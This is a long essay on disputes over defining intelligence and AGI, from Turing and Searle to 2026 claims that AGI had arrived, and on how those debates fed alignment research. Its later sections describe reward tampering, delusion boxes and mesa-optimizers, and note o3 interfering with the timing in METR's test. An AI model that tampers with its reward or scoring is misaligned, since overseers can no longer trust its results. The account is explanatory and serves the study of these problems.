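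Their complaint was reasonable. Computers had beaten people at arithmetic for decades while failing at things a toddler can do, and there might never be a day when a machine was level with people overall. But forecasting risk did not depend on there being such a day. Someone who rejected the notion of human-level intelligence could still have said when they expected a machine to do AI research without help.

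Muehlhauser defended vague terms with the history of the self-driving car. People had used the phrase since the 1930s without agreeing on whether, for example, a car that followed a buried cable would qualify. In 1995 a car drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. By 2013 Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still struggled with snow. Nobody could name the day the self-driving car arrived, yet engineers could always measure accident rates and how far a car drove without help. They couldn't tell how much each gain would contribute in the long run, and Muehlhauser thought AI researchers were in the same position.

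Even a carefully worded threshold can produce strange forecasts. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Such machines would seem able to do every job too, but the experts put the two events 69 years apart. At least some of that gap must come from how the experts pictured each event.

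### Conversation, employment and understanding

Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too unclear to answer, and in 1950 he replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Some critics thought the test was too easy, because judges are gullible. Others thought it was too hard, because the machine has to deceive the judge while the person only has to be honest.

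The test can be misleading as a threshold for danger. A machine that can design a virus but writes like a technical manual would fail, while a charming chatbot that knows very little might pass.

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson instead proposed an employment test, by which a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). Employers already judge whether someone can do a job, and observers can measure progress by counting the jobs that machines can do.

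This threshold could come far too late to serve as a warning. A machine that could only do AI research would fail almost the entire employment test, but it might still start an intelligence explosion. The test also depends on having a body. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which a program without a robot can't do, however well it plans.

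The philosopher John Searle objected to every test of this kind. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules call for and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so manipulating symbols can't by itself produce understanding.

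A well-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply agree with Searle about everything the man would write down, but say that the memorized program would understand Chinese even though the man did not.

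That agreement is what matters for a forecast about risk. Suppose the people outside ask how to break into a bank's network, and the answers work. The bank loses its money whether or not anything in the room understood the attack. "Understanding" can also mean an ability, such as coping with situations the rule book's author never foresaw, and a machine without it will make mistakes that others can predict. Yudkowsky was pointing to a missing ability when he complained that Cyc knew nothing about the real world, whereas Searle's complaint was not about ability, because he assumed from the start that the answers were perfect.

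Muehlhauser kept consciousness out of his definition of intelligence for a similar reason. He wrote that people usually care whether an AI performs well enough to replace workers or improve itself, not how it does so. But he thought machine consciousness mattered for the machines' sake. If nobody knows what makes a system conscious, developers might create and switch off millions of partly conscious machines that suffer and can't tell anyone. So if "real" understanding requires consciousness, it is a threshold for deciding how people should treat machines, but a poor one for judging how dangerous they are.

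### Chess, factoring and the moving standard

In July 2009 a LessWrong commenter asked whether any chess program deserved to be called intelligent, since the best ones seemed to rely on brute-force search, a few shortcuts and enormous databases. Another replied, "So what?" and wrote that someone killed by an unfriendly AI can't ask reality to undo the death because the AI used only brute-force search and a database of weapons technology. The doubting side accepted this but called it irrelevant, because the question was whether the program was intelligent, not whether it was effective. They argued that if brute force with a few shortcuts counted as intelligence, a program that factored numbers would be intelligent too.

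The chess programs' defender answered that people stop treating a task as a sign of true intelligence once a computer can reliably beat them at it. The defender claimed that people 150 years earlier would have considered factoring large numbers the pinnacle of intelligence, and that 50 years earlier they had thought the same of chess. In another 50 years, the defender added, the standard might be the ability to suffer from cognitive biases. A third commenter suggested a psychological cause. On this view, people call something intelligent when it seems animate, and it no longer seems animate once they understand its mechanism, so they will always stop calling AI systems intelligent after learning how they work.

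The critic answered the claim about factoring bluntly, saying that nobody had ever considered it the pinnacle of anything, and asked for a reference. The defender didn't supply one, but argued that people in the street couldn't factor 9,991 (97 × 103) and would think anyone who could was clever. The critic pointed out that the defender had first called factoring the height of intelligence and was now claiming only that it would impress a passer-by, and asked, "And you said I was moving goalposts?" The defender conceded that factoring was a bad example, because one could explain the method in about five minutes.

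The critic was right about factoring, but chess is a better example, because many people expected that only a broadly intelligent machine could play it superbly. Deep Blue proved that prediction wrong. Anyone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence had learned that playing it superbly doesn't require broad intelligence. The charge of moving the goalposts is fair when someone names a test as sufficient, sees a machine pass it, and then rejects the result without admitting that the test was wrong.

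Nothing in the thread helped predict when dangerous machines would arrive or what they would do. Within the first few messages, the remark about being killed by an AI had separated the question of whether a machine is dangerous from the question of whether it really understands. The commenters still spent most of their effort on the second question, which didn't affect the forecast.

### A machine passes the Turing test

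By 2025 researchers no longer had to guess what would happen when a machine passed Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judges and human witnesses. In each game a judge chatted with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

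Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with two sets of instructions. One told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The other added a persona, a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

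| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. The judges picked ELIZA much less often, so they were not just guessing. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more than half the time in both groups, which means they found it more convincing than the real people it competed against.

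The persona made a large difference, although it gave the model no new abilities. It mostly told GPT-4.5 to write shorter messages and seem to know less. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had in mind, in only 12%. Ignorance of something an AI would know was one of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human. The 2009 joke about cognitive biases had nearly come true in 16 years, though as a standard for humanness rather than intelligence. Jones and Bergen likewise conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

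Longer games or expert judges might give a different result, and Jones and Bergen recommend trying both. The judges' familiarity with language models made no consistent difference to their accuracy. At the start of 2026, *how to test for artificial general intelligence* proposed a harder "Turing-AGI Test", in which the judge can design any experience without revealing it in advance. This standard is higher, but it is stated openly, so developers know what a machine would have to do.

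A commenter on Szabo's blog defined the Singularity as the first time a computer passes the Turing test. By that definition, the Singularity has already happened. But hardly anyone who worried about the Singularity in 2011 was worried about a chatbot that could pass for human in conversation. Passing the test does matter for a narrower risk, since swindlers and propagandists can use a machine that strangers mistake for a person.

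### Fifty-seven percent of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to replace the vague threshold. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

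| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate rows are more useful than the total. The zero for storing memories means that neither model could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next, as a new employee does. That is a definite claim that anyone can check on later models. Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a newer model to their website by August 2026.

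Combining the rows into one score requires deciding what "general" means. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores differently. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Two people could therefore accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or had not started.

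The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later mathematical discovery could add a point. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. According to the company, an unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. Very few well-educated adults could follow that proof, let alone find it. But a person who had never proved anything could still outscore such a system by remembering events from the previous week.

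Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level minds and doesn't predict which jobs AI will automate. The evidence from late 2026 on Nilsson's test is mixed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark but 72.6% on a set of computer-use tasks. In Epoch AI's tests, the best models still fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. No system has come close to doing every paid job, many of which require physical work.

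### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A few days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society observed that neither man had given a definition or a test.

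Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a better case in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with the language models of the time. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks it wasn't trained for. This use of "general" is close to the word's meaning elsewhere, and it has the advantage that a machine doesn't need to be brilliant to qualify.

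Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* takes a similar view and accuses skeptics of moving the goalposts. Its main example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. When Huang made his claim, Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a machine would have to complete at least eight. Forrester thinks several of these would require something closer to superintelligence. Marcus had at least committed to a list before the argument about Astra began, but Forrester has a point that the list sets a much higher standard than a well-educated adult could meet.

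People who think AGI has not arrived give different reasons. In Information Age's article *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn better than people do from less. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark.

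Brockman had cited Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's puzzle games, but ARC Prize stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and one of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that the evidence was still lacking, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A scale from Google DeepMind also puts current systems below the threshold. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scale compares machines with skilled adults and reserves the label "competent AGI" for a system that beats half of them across a wide range of mental tasks. The 2025 version rates the best systems only as "emerging AGI", a lower grade.

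Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers don't hire at random. A company that needs an accountant wants someone better at accounting than the average adult. The comparison is sensible if the question is about jobs. But it also means a machine could do more than any single person can and still not be "competent", because no accountant is also a skilled translator, chemist and lawyer.

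### The case for dropping the term

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think the term AGI is itself the problem. They would replace it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and would also take on useful tasks that people can't do.

Goldfeder and colleagues start by denying that human intelligence is general. People find walking easy and chess hard because they evolved to walk, and they mistake the range of tasks they are good at for the range of all possible tasks. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, but Goldfeder and colleagues say he isn't objectively good at chess, because an ordinary computer can beat him.

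Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because the two sides disagree about whether "general" refers to what a brain could do in principle or to what it can do in a lifetime. Neither definition would change anyone's prediction about a machine.

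The paper then rejects the existing definitions of AGI. It argues that a good definition has to describe something possible, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because human abilities aren't general. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", fails because the list of tasks to check never stops growing. Definitions that cover every computable task describe something impossible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem.

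That last argument is weaker than it looks. The theorem gives all possible problems equal weight. Similarly, when Hibbard weighted environments equally, every agent got the same score. But Legg and Hutter's measure favors simple environments, so the theorem doesn't rule out doing well on it.

SAI has some advantages, since people can measure how fast a system learns a new task, and the term doesn't imply that a machine must resemble a person. But "important" is no clearer than "economically valuable". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as important. If SAI became popular, the companies building it would have the same reasons to announce that it had arrived.

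OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also given up on the term, calling it an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before his company announced the AGI era. Asked whether AGI was here, he said "sort of". But OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger. Declaring it would have had legal consequences, so any dispute about what to call AGI also involved money. Brockman pointed out in September that the term no longer triggers anything in the contract. Walsh thinks OpenAI still needs to "achieve" AGI to raise funds.

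### Which questions had answers

Aguilera Briones tested how far the choice of definition determines whether current systems count as AGI. He took the claim that they do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and judged it by several kinds of definition, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 each time.

| What the definition measures | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
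| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of abilities | No |
| A profile of scores on human mental tests | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague to measure | No answer |

He did all the scoring himself, and the evidence is now old. Newer results might change some of the answers, particularly the one on learning new skills. But everyone could check the reason for any change, and the answers would probably still differ from row to row.

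If the people arguing in September 2026 had stopped using the term "AGI", some of their disagreements would have disappeared. Agüera y Arcas and Bach, for example, could both accept that language models attempt an open-ended range of tasks and need vastly more text than a person to do it. They disagree about whether such a system counts as AGI, because Agüera y Arcas thinks the range makes it general and Bach thinks the inefficiency disqualifies it.

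Walsh's remark about eight-year-olds is different because it is a prediction. Anyone with access to Astra can look for such tasks, and the results will help show where the system can be trusted. Goertzel's claim about a creative spark is partly factual too. If he means that AI can't produce an important idea that no person has had, the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against him about AI in general, but not about Astra, since a stronger model found the proof. If he means something that no proof could show, he would have to explain what it is.

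The older thresholds divide in the same way. A machine can pass the standard Turing test, and no machine can yet do all the work people get paid for. These are facts about machines, and Hayes, Uther and Bundy could have made forecasts about either without accepting that "human-level intelligence" meant anything. It is still an open question whether any of these systems understands what it writes, in Searle's sense. Chalmers exempted "conscious," among other words, from his test, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who ask about AGI now want to know "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" Better answers from a machine can't settle these questions, because Searle already assumed perfect answers in his thought experiment.

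## Why the threads stalled, and whether that delayed or clarified alignment work

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people could try it, but they still argued about whether it was AGI. This weakens the simplest explanation for why earlier debates stalled, that nobody had a capable machine to test claims on.

### Four explanations for the stalls

The lack of machines to test kept factual questions open. In 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a machine trained on approval would end up pursuing, and neither could train one to find out. But Hanson and Yudkowsky had no better machines in 2008, and they still made forecasts about Cyc that a reader could score 15 years later. The lack of machines alone therefore can't explain why other people turned from forecasts to definitions.

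The definition of intelligence mattered professionally to people who were building AGI. In a May 2007 message that Tintner (2007) quoted in his reply, Wang admitted that many people considered the discussion "a waste of time", but he thought it was still necessary for guiding research. He had designed his own system, NARS, to fit his definition, so giving up the definition would have meant conceding that NARS had the wrong aim. Yet he did not argue as if he had to win, telling Tintner that people pursued five different goals under the name "AI" and that a working definition needn't cover them all. Professional stakes also explain only the builders' behavior. Molloy on the Extropians list and Dmytry on LessWrong were not defending designs of their own, and they held on to their definitions at least as stubbornly.

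A definition could also affect which side had to prove its case in arguments about danger. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, said so in May 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked him whether the Singularity Institute's work was useful. In the transcript, which the two edited together, Tallinn called intelligence "highly explosive" because of what people had done to the planet in the last 100,000 years (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He said a machine that exceeded people as much as people exceed insects would change everything, so "the burden of proof shifts" to those who say the institute's activities can't be useful.

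If intelligence is whatever allowed people to transform the Earth, more of it looks dangerous until somebody shows otherwise. But if it is the ability to answer questions, as Molloy held, those warning of danger have to explain why a machine that answers questions would do anything else. Each side therefore had a reason to resist the other's definition before the argument had begun. Dmytry did this when he complained that "scary AI" was scary by definition.

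A definition can't really settle who has to prove what. Tallinn's case depended on a comparison between machines and human history, which his opponents could dispute on the facts. It also concluded that a particular organization could reduce the danger, which doesn't follow from the danger being huge. Karnofsky illustrated this objection with a bomb in a room. If nobody there knows anything about bombs, he said, their ideas probably won't help the bomb squad when it arrives.

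The last explanation is that newcomers kept restarting the argument on open forums, which Yudkowsky had tried to prevent on SL4 by favoring advanced topics. This can explain why a forum had the same argument many times, but not why experienced members failed to finish it. The people in the stalled exchanges were mostly regulars. Wang gave his 2007 message the subject line "definitions of intelligence, again?!", and he joined in partly because some subscribers already knew his definition.

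Karnofsky and Tallinn's emails make a useful comparison. Karnofsky proposed a program that only predicts the results of possible actions and prints them. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and the next day he divided it into three cases:

1. The program can't predict what changes to its own code would do. Then it is no more powerful than its makers, and there is no sudden takeoff.
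2. It can predict this, and it makes the changes. This is the usual intelligence explosion.
3. It could improve itself but doesn't. Then it is safe only until someone connects it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks what to do next and does it.

Karnofsky compared his program to Google Maps, which gives directions but doesn't drive the car, and added that hooking up a car to it was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He and his correspondent went on to disagree about which case was most likely, but neither stopped to define intelligence. There were only two of them, they were writing in private, and they had a practical decision to discuss. We can't tell from one exchange which of these helped, but it does show that a stall wasn't inevitable, even without a capable machine.

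Of the four explanations, the burden of proof best fits the most hostile threads, and the research programs fit the AGI list. The lack of machines explains why the factual questions stayed open even after people had identified them.

### Words that people have reason to fight over

The word "intelligence" may also have helped stall the threads. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why people never stop arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. He thought these disputes were genuine and that both sides could have "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", even though no argument would settle them.

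Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style, with one relying on speed and another on direction or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whoever plays best, and each team's supporters keep insisting that theirs does. They all admire the same past team but disagree about what made it great. He listed seven conditions for a concept of this kind, and "intelligence" meets most of them.

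| Gallie's condition | "Intelligence" in the archives |
|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Yes. Molloy used it as a term of honor |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. They include learning, planning and prediction |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes. Wang put learning first, and Legg and Hutter put success first |
| What counts can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Chess lost its standing after Deep Blue |
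| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Mostly. Wang did, and expected it to continue |
| All sides accept a common original example | Among people building AGI, but not in the arguments about risk |
| Competition between the uses plausibly improves the achievement | Perhaps in research, where Wang thought each approach was fruitful |

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for two things and so don't actually disagree. Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's idea to AGI but leaves open whether people share an original example. Wang thought they did, and called human intelligence the only widely accepted sample. That fits Wang and Goertzel, who both wanted to build something that could do what people do, but it fits Yudkowsky less well, since he counted natural selection as an optimization process.

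Gallie's account does not mean that arguments about risk had to stall. He contrasted contested concepts with rival scientific hypotheses, which compete under accepted methods until most of them suffer a "definite or judicial knock-out". A forecast about what a machine will do is a hypothesis of this kind. In a footnote, he added that when people are only classifying facts, it would be absurd to insist on one classification without a specific evidential or methodological reason. People fight over a classification when applying it is also a form of praise.

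This helps explain why Yudkowsky's switch from "intelligence" to "optimization process" only partly worked. Being called an optimization process is not an honor, so the new term removed one reason to argue. But by 2012 some LessWrong readers heard it as an accusation and resisted it for that reason.

Aguilera Briones predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the argument about AGI. The dispute over Astra, which began a few months after he wrote this, fits his prediction. He says his claim doesn't cover alignment research on how systems behave and what risks they pose, because that research "proceeds without the label".

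### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

Loosemore complained in 2007 that every definition of intelligence was either circular or cut off from the real world. People studying heat once had a similar problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to know its temperature at each point, which required a thermometer they already trusted. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings from thermometers filled with three different liquids. All three agree at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers calibrated them at those points.

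| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The definition of temperature wasn't precise enough to determine which column was correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang argues that scientists had to develop the concept and its measurement together, in rounds. They started with the feeling of hot and cold. Then they built thermoscopes, which showed that one thing was warmer than another but gave no numbers. Scientists could use these to correct the feelings they had started from. Thermometers with numbered scales came next. In the 19th century, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other, since a type that gives inconsistent readings under the same conditions can't be reliable.

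NYU's notes on the later chapters include an example from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of liquids. The vessel's own temperature affected the result. He could have avoided this error by starting the vessel at the temperature of the mixture, but that was what he was trying to find out. Chang's solution is to guess, measure, reset the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat.

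Suppose we mix one cup of water at 80° with two cups at 20°, so the correct answer is 40°. The vessel absorbs as much heat as one cup of water and starts at 50°, halfway between the two temperatures. The first measurement is 42.5°. Starting the vessel at the previous measurement each time gives about 40.6° on the second round and about 40.2° on the third. The procedure is circular, but every round removes three quarters of the error.

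Something similar could have happened with intelligence, but it needed instruments. Between 2001 and 2012 the lists had several definitions and almost nothing to test them on. Neither Legg and Hutter's measure nor Yudkowsky's produced an exact score for a real system, so people could compare each new definition only with other definitions. Chollet's puzzles, by contrast, have gone through three versions since 2019, as AI systems learned to solve the earlier ones. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still calls AI measurement "nascent" and says that evaluations often rely on improvised metrics with no coherent theory.

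The comparison with temperature may also be too hopeful. The three thermometers give different distances between two temperatures, but at every point in the table they put them in the same order. Tests of AI often give different orders, as when GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 changed places depending on the tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call "Ballung" concepts. One of their examples is poverty, which has so many sides that a single number loses part of the meaning, so researchers have to use a table of separate measures. If intelligence is more like poverty than temperature, better instruments will produce better tables but never a single scale. A forecaster who wants to know whether a machine can do AI research wouldn't need a single scale, since the table would have a row for that ability.

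### The case that the arguments caused delay

Participants often thought these debates wasted their time. Goertzel and Loosemore both grew impatient with arguing over definitions, and Hibbard and Yudkowsky's long exchange changed neither man's forecast. Several experts declined to forecast human-level AI because they found the term unclear.

It is harder to show that alignment research lost anything. Most people in these threads would not have spent that time on a technical paper. The experts were answering a question about dates, and none said they would have worked on safety if the term had been clearer. Tallinn gave a different reason for the lack of interest in 2011, which was that AI developers often weren't aware of the problem. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, urging other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit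 that he's right".

The best evidence of delay is the response of Dario Amodei, who was on the same call and later co-founded Anthropic. He objected to the institute's whole way of describing the problem, and found the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He was willing to be cautious, but he worried that the steps people thought would prevent a disaster might be the ones most likely to cause it. He set the argument aside in 2011 largely because of its terms. Five years later he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described several of the same worries as problems in machine learning.

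But machine learning had improved enormously in those five years. Amodei may have needed better words less than he needed better systems to think about, and we can't separate the effects of the two from his case.

The forums' private vocabulary may have kept other researchers away. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to list features, including close networks and shared jargon, that gave the community influence but also created a risk of everyone thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests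 that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

Definitions played a part in this, because people who replaced "intelligence" with "really powerful optimization process" understood one another better, but newcomers from universities had one more term to learn. These studies describe the community after it had money and staff, so they don't measure how many researchers the vocabulary put off before then.

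### From definitions to research problems

If the arguments clarified anything, later research should contain ideas that came from them. The clearest example begins with Legg and Hutter's remark that an agent in full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum. Between 2011 and 2012, several theorists, including Mark Ring, Laurent Orseau, Daniel Dewey and Hibbard, worked on versions of this problem. Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box", a device an agent uses to change what it observes so that the world seems to be going well.

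Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, brought these ideas together at DeepMind. They distinguish the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. In their example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and

reward = number of diamonds in the goal area − number of rocks in the goal area

The program that computes this reward is part of the world. If the agent can rewrite it to count rocks in its favor, the agent will get more observed reward by pushing rocks, even though its designers wanted something else. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. The agent could also leave the program alone and feed it false information about the grid, as in the delusion box.

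They say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to make something happen if it can do so and if this would increase its observed reward. To look for such goals, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through the reward program to the agent's reward, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with the program. One way to break the chain is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that installing a more generous one later would not make a plan look better. They state clearly that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

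This work turned an argument about what a superintelligence would want into a question about a particular design. It also separates two kinds of cheating that are both called "hacking". The boat that went in circles collecting points was exploiting a badly chosen reward, which Everitt and colleagues don't count as tampering. When o3 disabled part of the timing in METR's test, it interfered with the scoring itself, which is much closer to tampering as they define it. Everitt and colleagues thank Hibbard, Ord, Armstrong and Leike in the acknowledgments, so people from the older debates had a direct part in the paper.

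A second line runs from Yudkowsky's optimization processes to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper cites his 2008 measure, by which an observer could recognize an optimizer from its results. But Daniel Filan had pointed out in 2018 that a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without trying to do anything. The paper therefore defines an optimizer by what happens inside it. The system must search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents itself, which a person designing bottle caps does but a bottle cap doesn't.

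The definition made a new question possible. Training a neural network is a search through possible networks for one that scores well. The resulting network might also carry out searches of its own, with an objective nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they chose as the opposite of "meta". They split alignment into two problems:

| Problem | The two things that must match |
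|---|---|
| Outer alignment | What the designers want, and what training rewards |
| Inner alignment | What training rewards, and what the trained system pursues |

Suppose designers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and it will score equally well either way. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to look for red things will navigate skillfully to the wrong place. Yudkowsky's 2006 example of smiling faces had the same structure, but he and Hibbard had no separate names for a badly chosen reward and a badly learned goal. Much of Hibbard's defense concerned the reward, while Yudkowsky's example of the two rules concerned what the machine would learn from it.

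On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that a definition in terms of mechanism "lets us make a lot of arguments". One of them is that training may favor networks that search, because search is fairly simple and works in many situations. Other researchers preferred to return to a definition based on behavior. *The ground of optimization*, from 2020, defines an optimizing system by its tendency to reach a small set of target states from many different starting points, even if something disturbs it. A heated room with a thermostat meets this definition because it returns to 20° after someone opens a window, but a bottle doesn't, because it stays open after someone removes the cap.

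These two definitions conflict, but debate over them did not stall, because each suggests something to examine. Researchers using one look for search inside a network, while those using the other disturb a system and see whether it recovers. By then, precision also had a practical use. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the lack of a formal specification of optimization held back people who wanted to check networks mathematically for dangerous optimization.

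Links to Yudkowsky's October 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* roughly show when this happened. The archive copy lists about 50 later posts that refer to it. Nearly three quarters date from 2018 or after, and none appeared between late October 2014 and late April 2018. The idea became useful to many more people once there were trained networks to apply it to, though LessWrong's relaunch around then must account for some of the increase.

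The evidence for a third line of influence, from Legg's measure to DeepMind's founding aims, is weaker, and the link is inferred from Legg's career. He co-founded the company, and one of its best-known early programs learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, which looks like a small-scale version of an agent earning reward in many environments. But reinforcement learning is older than Legg and Hutter's formula, and a company could have chosen the same games without the formula.

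Legg's later work is more clearly connected to alignment. In 2018 Legg, Leike, Everitt and others proposed a research plan called reward modeling, in which a system learns from people's feedback what to reward. They were trying to answer a question that Legg and Hutter's framework had left open, which was who decides the reward. That year Legg, Leike and Amodei also worked together on teaching agents to play Atari games from human preferences and demonstrations.

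### Was a single-minded maximizer the wrong picture?

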